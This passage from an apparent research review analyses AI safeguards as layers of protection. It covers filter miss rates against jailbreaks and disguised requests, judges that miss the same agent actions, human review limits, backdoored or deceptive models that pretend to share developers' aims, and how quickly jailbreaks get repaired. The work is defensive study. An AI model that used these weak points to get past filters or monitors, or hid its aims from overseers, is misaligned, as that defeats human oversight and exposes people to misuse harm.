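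Plant designers set the PFD first and then look for a design that achieves it without too many false trips, whereas filter developers often fix the false-alarm rate and accept whatever miss rate results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first filters of this type, reports thresholds chosen to catch the most test attacks while keeping added refusals at or below 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations. This approach is understandable for a product with millions of harmless users, but it does not ensure that the miss rate is low enough for the harm in question.

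A false-alarm rate also applies only to the traffic it was measured on. Karne's thresholds flag 1% of one set of chat logs but 2.0% to 3.6% of another. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the second set raises WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If the layers fail together because they respond to wording in the same way, retraining one of them should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, of which the model answers 105 in their indirect version. Every retrained guard still flagged 1% of ordinary traffic:

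| Training material | Misses on the 105 answered requests | False alarms on harmless indirect requests | False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 58% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 2% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| The same, with harmless requests also in three wordings | 11% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
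| The same, with extra harmless requests that contain alarming words | 12% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guard in the third row was trained on data in which only harmful requests were worded indirectly, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data corrected most of this. For the version in the last row, Karne also penalized the guard for changing its scores on harmless text.

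The guard from the fourth row reduces the share of indirect test requests that get past both layers from about 41% to 6%. A second filter at the same false-alarm budget did not produce a comparable reduction. Retraining reduces β, the share of failures with a common cause, as defined for the two relief valves.

The same language model rewrote the training and test requests, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar material. On 24 outside benchmarks, the unmodified guard misses 56% of harmful requests and the guard from the fourth row misses 45%. Karne also tried a common way to cut false alarms, adding 1,350 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from a standard benchmark, but the guard then lost its entire gain on the outside benchmarks.

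### What developers have published

Anthropic's 2025 figures for its first filters come closest to a conditional miss rate. On a set of test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the unfiltered model complied 86% of the time. With filters on the request and the output, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Dividing 0.044 by 0.86 gives a miss rate of about 5% for attacks that got past the model's trained refusal. That refusal had a PFD of 0.86 against these attacks, so most of the protection came from the filters.

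This 5% is not directly comparable with Llama Guard 3's 65%. Anthropic's filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they checked the answer as well as the request. The two tests also used different attacks.

The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month of running in the background. The paper defines this figure as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05%.

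In this version, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the filter then decides using a combined score. This keeps cost and false alarms low, but it counts as a single protection layer because a request gets through if either stage clears it. If the probe missed 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage cleared 5% of the rest, the filter would miss about 7%, not the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the two rates.

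Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. Karne's data partly support this. Averaging Qwen3Guard with a probe left 225 misses, compared with 245 and 270 for the two separately. However, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed fewer than the combination.

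The paper measures robustness as successes per attempt by paid testers, which is not a miss rate. A success is an attack that gets usable answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the new system, or 0.005 per thousand, and 13 in 695,000 on the older one, or 0.019 per thousand. But a single success is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the older system's observed rate, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. The attempts are also not independent, since a tester may refine one idea over many of them. And once someone has found a working attack, how often it works afterwards has little to do with how many attempts it took to find.

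Using automated tools and substantial effort, skilled testers outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked on all the questions against an intermediate version. In broader research on layered filters, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that conventional attacks never succeeded but staged attacks succeeded 71% of the time, even though the filters could block up to 15% of harmless requests.

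Google DeepMind has published miss rates by type of request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested filters for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses, but are not measurements of the deployed system. They compared a probe with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a filter:

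| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses on short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on conversations that turn harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Misses on disguised harmful requests | 20.7% | 42.5% |

A LOPA that used the probe's 8.6% miss rate for every kind of request would underestimate the miss rate on disguised requests by a factor of about five. The last row is the closest to a conditional miss rate, because the researchers checked that the model's response to each disguised request was harmful.

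Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a miss. Security professionals therefore get far more of the false alarms than other users, which an overall false-alarm rate would not show.

OpenAI's best-known figure is older and comes from its monitor for biological risks on the o3 and o4-mini models. The monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests, according to Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*. OpenAI has since taken that system out of production. A block rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

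Developers have a reason to publish less than an analyst would like. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. But publishing the miss rate for each broad type of request, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, would reveal much less than describing the requests that get through.

Outside testing does not necessarily fill the gap. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters when the biosecurity group assessed the new model in 2026. This let the testers see what the model could do, but not how often the filters would have stopped it. Rerunning the same requests with the filters on would give the filters' conditional miss rate, as Anthropic's comparison did in 2025.

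## Checks on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to run commands on a computer or change records in a database. A chatbot's harmful answer does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent can delete a database with a single command. Developers therefore put checks between the agent and its tools. One check is a list of fixed rules that blocks any command containing a known dangerous pattern. Another is a second language model, called a judge, which reads each proposed command and allows or blocks it.

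Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks miss the same actions. The test set has 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should block. Yang ran them past a layer of 174 rules and four judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that every check in a stack misses:

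| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge (Claude Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Of the 59 dangerous actions that Claude Opus misses, Claude Haiku also misses 29, while the rules miss only seven. Multiplying the individual miss rates therefore gives nearly the right joint miss rate for the rules and a judge, but underestimates the rate for the two judges by a factor of almost five.

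### The effective number of layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into an effective number of layers. This is how many independent layers, all with the stack's average miss rate, would together miss as much as the real stack does. The average is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates:

effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate)

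- Two judges: ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 = 1.3.
- Rules and one judge: the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 = 2.1.

The second judge counts as about a third of an independent layer, and the rules count as a whole one. A result slightly above 2 means that the rules and the judge miss the same actions a little less often than chance would predict. But the estimate rests on only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5.

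The formula's lowest possible value depends on the two checks' miss rates. It occurs when the checks are fully dependent, so that the worse one misses everything the better one misses and the joint miss rate equals the better one's. The value is then exactly 1 if both miss 10.5%, but 1.6 if one misses 50% and the other 5%, even though the worse check adds nothing. An analyst has to compare each result with this minimum, which is 1.00 for the two judges above and 1.06 for the rules and Claude Opus.

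The other pairs show the same pattern. When Yang counts a referral to a person as a miss, the six pairs of judges score between 1.2 and 1.4, and the four pairs that combine rules with a judge score between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together count as only 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies hardly helps, since a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scores about 1.3 when paired with any of the others.

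Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent. Yang set a standard for independence before collecting the final data from three of the judges, and no pair met it, partly because joint misses were rare. Yang also developed the rule layer, and all three collections of test actions come from the same project. The results do not apply to an adaptive attacker.

### What another check adds

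A developer choosing a new check would normally look for the one with the lowest miss rate. Yang tested that approach by adding different checks to stacks of three judges. Four such stacks are possible, and they miss between 19 and 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, again counting referrals as misses:

| Check added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Further dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
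| Rules | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 or 3 |

The extra cloud rules lower the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but catch nothing new for the stack, because every judge already caught nearly all the actions they add. An ordinary LOPA would predict that a fifth fewer dangerous actions get through, but the number stays the same because the rules' conditional miss rate (their miss rate on actions the judges miss) has not changed. The list of 50 patterns catches two or three actions that all three judges miss, even though it looks useless by itself.

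A low conditional miss rate on one set of actions may not carry over to another. The rules miss about 6% of dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections, but their developers had tuned them on the first and patched them after seeing failures on the second. The third collection covers cloud services, databases and other areas that the rules were not written for, and there the rules miss 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if the rules and a judge fail independently on this collection, the rules let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses. An analyst who used the overall miss rate of 13.4% for this kind of work would underestimate the risk about fourfold.

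Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky scripts collected by another research team. The rules missed 77% of them and three judges missed between 60% and 73%, counting a warning alone as a miss. On these scripts, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between full dependence and independence. The near-independence in the main test may therefore hold only where the checks catch most dangerous actions.

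A judge can also change without its user's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout the main test, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the change was the model name in the log. Versions can perform very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised four false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. Yang ran the two under slightly different conditions. A process plant would review a change like this before making it. A developer who rents a judge over the internet can at least record which version answered and repeat the test when the version changes.

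When nobody has measured a joint miss rate, the only safe estimate for two redundant checks is the lower of their separate miss rates. That gives no credit at all for the second check. Dependence matters much less if the checks divide the work instead of duplicating it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three checks for a robot that a language model controls:

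- whether the plan follows the user's instructions and the rules,
- whether the robot is in surroundings it is certified for,
- whether its movements are physically safe.

The robot is safe only if all three conditions hold. If each check fails to ensure its condition 1% of the time, the chance that at least one condition is violated is between 1% and 3%, however the failures are correlated. Assuming independence gives 2.97%, which understates the risk by at most 0.03 percentage points.

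### Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Software engineers encountered this problem forty years ago. To make critical programs more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority answer. They estimated the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared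 with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

The students had worked separately but made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented them.

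Programs written by different coding agents can also share faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents built on models from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

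Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. However, more than half the failures counted in the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

Two checks can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the relation, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985:

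joint miss rate = product of the separate miss rates + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 21% of dangerous actions are hard, and each of two judges misses a random half of those and none of the rest. Each judge misses 10.5% of all dangerous actions. Both judges miss 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.3%, which is almost exactly what Yang measured for the two Claude models.

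Real judges may also share a blind spot. For example, similar training data could leave them all unable to recognise a certain kind of attack. A better judge should help with hard cases, but a shared blind spot calls for a different kind of check.

Yang tried to separate the two explanations by rating each action's difficulty according to how many of the other checks missed it. Differences in difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks supplied the ratings and how referrals were counted. It is hard to get a firm answer this way because most of the raters are language models, and an action that falls into a blind spot they all share would look difficult. Yang also tested whether judges fail together more often on disguised commands, such as encoded ones, than on others of similar difficulty. They seemed to do so less often, but there were at most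 three joint misses on disguised commands.

### Sending doubtful actions to a person

Each check in Yang's test could also return "review", which refers the action to a person. The OpenAI judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other judges did it for between two and 17. The OpenAI judge misses eight dangerous actions (1.4%) if referrals count as catches, which makes it look by far the best, but 55 (9.8%) if they count as misses, which is similar to the other judges.

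This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Each time, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that refers most often. For instance, adding the OpenAI judge to the other three appeared to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but eight of those were only referrals. Counting referrals as misses also halved the apparent advantage of using a judge from a second company.

A referral is a request to another layer, the reviewer, who has a response time and a miss rate. It stops a dangerous action only if the action waits and the reviewer rejects it before it runs. Yang's test had no reviewers, but assuming that a reviewer rejects 90% of dangerous actions gives these results for the OpenAI judge:

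| What happens to the 47 referred actions | Dangerous actions that run | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All run before anyone looks | 55 | 9.8% |
| Half wait for a reviewer | 34 | 6.0% |
| All wait for a reviewer | 13 | 2.3% |

How many actions a person can review depends on how many the checks refer, including harmless ones. If agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the checks refer 3% of them, a reviewer who takes two minutes over each needs ten hours. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model this limit for the staff who handle security alerts:

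share of alerts reviewed = capacity ÷ number of alerts, up to a maximum of 1

In their example, reviewers confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, and the system automatically blocks whatever they have no time to review. The last column below applies the same figures to a system that lets unreviewed actions run:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Harmless events blocked | Attacks stopped if unreviewed alerts are blocked | Attacks stopped if unreviewed alerts are let through |
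|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12.6% | 97.1% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 10.9% | 95.9% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The second column is for the system that blocks unreviewed actions by default. In that system, more review reduces false alarms but also lowers detection, because reviewers release a tenth of the real attacks they see. If unreviewed actions are allowed to run instead, nearly all the protection depends on having enough reviewers.

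Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some intermediate share of alerts is best. Their formulas do not support this if each missed attack, false alarm and review has a fixed cost. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, so reviewing either all alerts or none gives the lowest total cost. An intermediate share could be best if reviewers looked at the most doubtful alerts first or became less accurate when busy, but the model includes neither effect. The model also uses illustrative figures and assumes that the automatic checks are independent.

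A developer could instead hold every referred action until someone has reviewed it. This preserves the protection but makes the agent wait, and a reviewer with a growing queue has a reason to approve actions quickly. If several checks refer actions to the same reviewer, that reviewer still counts as only one human layer, just as one shift of plant operators counts only once per scenario. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Showing the proposed action first and the verdict afterwards would reduce this dependence.

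### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that developers who combine several of these techniques may get much less protection than they expect, because the same conditions could defeat several at once.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

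- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Combining debate with representation engineering is more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, only the last condition on the list threatens both techniques. It is still unknown whether debate works in practice or combines well with current training.

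They cite a 2024 study that gives their concern some experimental support. Researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger, and three standard techniques, including training on human ratings, failed to remove the behaviour.

But their table comes from reasoning about the techniques, and they call it exploratory. It is also not entirely consistent with their text, since it lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while they write that it may be prone to both. More importantly, two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without always failing together when it arises. Suppose the condition arises in 20% of cases and each technique then independently fails half the time. Either technique alone would fail in 10% of cases, but both would fail in only 5%, so adding the second would still halve the risk.

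It is also doubtful that techniques applied to the same model count as separate layers. Adjusting a shutdown function does not alter the relief valve, but a second round of training changes the model that the first round produced and may undo some of the first round's effect. Figures for each technique used separately may therefore be of little use in estimating how well the two work together, even if their weaknesses are unrelated.

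Evidence against Dung and Mai's argument would have to come from a test like Yang's. Researchers could train many models with known bad behaviour, apply one technique, and keep the models on which it failed. If a second technique worked on those models as often as on any others, the two techniques would not tend to fail on the same models in practice, even if the table suggests they would. Such a test would be least convincing for deception, because a model that can hide its aims from both techniques might also hide them from the researchers checking the result.

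## A safety case for misuse: safeguards that are repaired after they fail

When someone finds a way past an AI filter, the developer can retrain the filter, often within days. An attacker who wants to cause large-scale harm may need months to prepare. A safeguard that fails can therefore still prevent the harm if the developer notices the failure and repairs the safeguard before the attacker is ready.

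In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build an argument around safeguards that are repaired after they fail. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones until someone can check each against tests or expert judgement. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the paper shows what a real company would have to demonstrate, but not that any company has done so.

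### The claim and the threat

The main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much harm only by helping novices along one known path.
- With the safeguards and a policy of repairing them, its help along that path stays below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

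The threshold is like LOPA's tolerable frequency, except that it limits the expected harm the assistant adds. The developer chooses this threshold. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

The safety case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks, so it does not cover experts or quick attacks.

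The assistant is trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters check both requests and its answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the filters every 24 hours on any new ones.

### Measuring effort instead of a miss rate

The developer measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Paid testers, called a red team, then try to get the answers from the protected assistant. They may reword the requests, take them in any order and use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). For each tester, the developer then plots requests fulfilled against time spent.

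When an attacker adapts and keeps trying until something works, effort is a better measure than a miss rate. Measuring effort also removes the need to multiply the layers' miss rates, because the testers have to get past the refusal training and the filters together.

The developer tests account bans separately, since real bans would waste the testers' time. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time a novice would need to get a new one. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

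A tester with one good jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the filters' next daily retraining. The developer therefore also retrains them whenever a tester has gotten three requests answered, assuming that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains real data of a similar kind. In a public challenge, testers tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The model was protected by an earlier version of the company's filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

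Other testers have been faster. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a whole class of harmful requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The testers and targets differ too much to establish a trend, but a developer could not safely assume that jailbreaking a new model would take 50 hours.

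### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. A novice's chance of success grows with the time invested, and novices differ in how long they are willing to continue. Safeguards make the same progress take longer:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them

The expected harm per year is then the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from one success. Uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

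For illustration, suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and anyone who completes the necessary work has a 1% chance of success. Novices give up at a constant rate, after 60 days on average, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/60):

| Situation | Days of work needed | Share who continue that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 5.0% | 0.0050 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 90 | 22.3% | 0.0223 |
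| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 8.2% | 0.0082 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.0173 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.0032. The safeguards remove about four-fifths of the added risk, even though a novice can still get every request answered with enough work.

The table assumes that evading the safeguards takes 60 days. A skilled person would need only 50 hours, or about six working days, to find one jailbreak, and adding six days to the 90 would reduce the uplift by only 12%. Most of the protection would come from repairing the safeguards. If the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak after ten days, someone who needs the assistant for 90 days has to find nine of them, which takes about 56 days.

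A novice may also copy a jailbreak that someone else published. If it works on every request and the developer does not fix it, the evasion time falls to almost nothing for all novices at once, and the uplift rises from 0.0032 to 0.0173. With a published jailbreak, failures can therefore share a cause across attempts as well as across layers.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A cautious enough number may be hard to choose, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

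### How quickly the developer must respond

The developer tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary and stands for whatever response time a real developer can achieve.

They check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk passes the threshold three months later, because novices need time to use the assistant, so a response within one month is fast enough in that example. It would be too slow if an attacker could cause the harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

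The calculation resembles the one for a late response to a tank alarm, with months instead of minutes. Suppose the time novices need to prepare an attack has a lognormal distribution with a median of three months, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. For attempts that begin when the safeguard fails:

- One month is ln(1 ÷ 3) = −1.10 standard deviations from the median, so about 14% finish within a month.
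- One week is ln(7 ÷ 91) = −2.57 standard deviations from the median, so about 0.5% finish within a week.

The next table compares this with a faster threat that has the same spread:

| Time until the safeguard works again | Finished if the median is three months | Finished if the median is three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | less than 0.001% | 14% |
| 1 week | 0.5% | 80% |
| 1 month | 14% | 99% |
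| 2 months | 34% | 99.9% |

The time in the first column starts when the safeguard fails, but the month in the safety case starts when the developer identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulates privately for a month before the developer notices it, a one-month response leaves the safeguard down for two months. More attempts also begin during the longer outage. If they begin at a steady rate, about six times as many finish during a two-month outage as during a one-month one.

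These figures assume that restoring the safeguard stops every unfinished attempt. This is false if the assistant has already given the novice the information that mattered. Suppose novices need the assistant only for the first fifth of their preparation. With a one-month outage, 70% of those who began when the safeguard failed get all the help they need, while 14% finish the whole preparation. With a one-week outage, 17% get all the help they need and 0.5% finish.

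Clymer and colleagues assume that novices ask a fixed number of questions a day and gain little from extra answers. But someone who expects the developer to block a jailbreak tomorrow has a good reason to ask everything today. Anthropic concedes that a novice might quickly get a useful plan from a model and then carry it out over a longer period without the model's help. It says it is not confident about how likely this is, though it considers sustained advice much more useful to a novice.

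### Finding and fixing a jailbreak

A delayed layer can begin only when someone notices the jailbreak. Anthropic runs larger classifiers on conversations after they happen, when the classifiers don't have to keep up with the user. It also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets, and offers $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

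The next step is usually to retrain the filter. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several ways to do this from very few examples of an attack. Retraining a guard model cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold after one example of each attack strategy. Matching text patterns worked equally well on attacks of the same kind but lost more of its advantage on new variants.

Anthropic tried a similar method on about 16,000 prompts from its red-team tests. It asked language models to write variations on the earlier half of the prompts, trained a filter on those variations and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a quick repair may also block more legitimate users.

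Developers need to retrain filters even when nobody has reported a new jailbreak, because attacks change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), detectors that learned from their own classifications performed worse when retrained monthly than weekly, and worse still when retrained every two months.

A ban stops a person instead of a technique, so it can work even when the developer does not yet understand that person's jailbreak, but only if the person can't easily open another account. In the example safety case, the developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue. A user who needs just a few answers could get them before the ban. The Frontier Model Forum says that human review of flagged conversations is slow and hard to expand.

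The last resort is to restrict access to the model. Anthropic had to do this on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

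Anthropic argued throughout that the jailbreak was minor because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The 19 days without access therefore include time spent settling the matter with the government, so they are a poor measure of how long the repair took. The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a model from all its users within hours.

Anthropic has published these response times:

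| Step | Time | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new filter | 30–40 minutes | 2025 |
| Test the new filter | 1–2 hours | 2025 |
| Put it into service | Days in some cases | 2025 |
| Fix a weakness by adjusting the filters | Often 1–10 days | 2025 |
| Develop a new kind of defence | Weeks to months | 2025 |
| Act on a change that undermines the safety argument | Within 30 days | 2025 |
| Withdraw Fable 5 after the government's order | Same day | 2026 |
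| Restore Fable 5 with a new filter | 19 days | 2026 |

Training the filter takes less than an hour, so a faster training method would hardly shorten the response. Most of the delay comes from noticing the jailbreak, deciding what to do and deploying the new filter. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised in 2026 to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but gave no deadline for completing them. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, so the response would come too late to prevent the first harm.

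Reporting a jailbreak does not guarantee a repair either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says developers listen to reports but set their own timetables and do not promise to act. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

In 2025, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most about one day in five to ten. In LOPA, a layer out of service that often would have a PFD of 0.1 to 0.2. At that rate, a novice who needs 30 days of access would take 150 to 300 days to finish the work, but one who needs only a single day could wait for the next jailbreak.

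None of these repairs reaches copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old copies. Training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can also undo a model's refusals, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A safety case for released weights therefore cannot rely on later repair and would have to show, for example, that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that other defences in society would limit the harm.

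### Whether to put a number on the remaining risk

Anthropic measured testers' effort and its own repair times but did not convert them into expected harm. According to its 2025 report, no solid real-world statistics exist for the risk of AI helping someone build such weapons. Anthropic therefore set a mostly qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

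In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue more generally against relying on probabilities. A probabilistic risk analysis requires a list of everything that could go wrong and how often each item happens. They argue that language models are too new and complex for such a list, especially when attackers adapt. Instead, they suggest using strategies that don't require known probabilities, and they draw more than 100 of these from other fields. Examples include combining different kinds of filters and designing software to hand over to a person when something unusual happens.

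In an earlier project to reduce false statements by a language model, 15% of the strategies in the catalogue were both highly promising and new to the project. This suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but it doesn't show how much the strategies reduce risk, and the project did not involve attackers.

The best argument for their position is that the result can depend on inputs nobody can measure. If the standard deviation in the lognormal example is 1.5 instead of 1, the share of attempts that finish within a week rises from 0.5% to about 4%. Developers don't have records of enough real attempts to tell which value is right. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can also appear more precise than it is.

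The best argument for estimating risk numerically is that a developer has to decide how quickly a safeguard must be repaired, and advice to respond quickly does not settle whether a week is acceptable. Chemical companies had the same difficulty before they developed LOPA. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having none. The Frontier Model Forum suggests varying the inputs of such models to find out which ones affect the remaining risk most. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent work that divides attacks into steps and estimates each one. Researchers have applied this method to nine cybersecurity risks.

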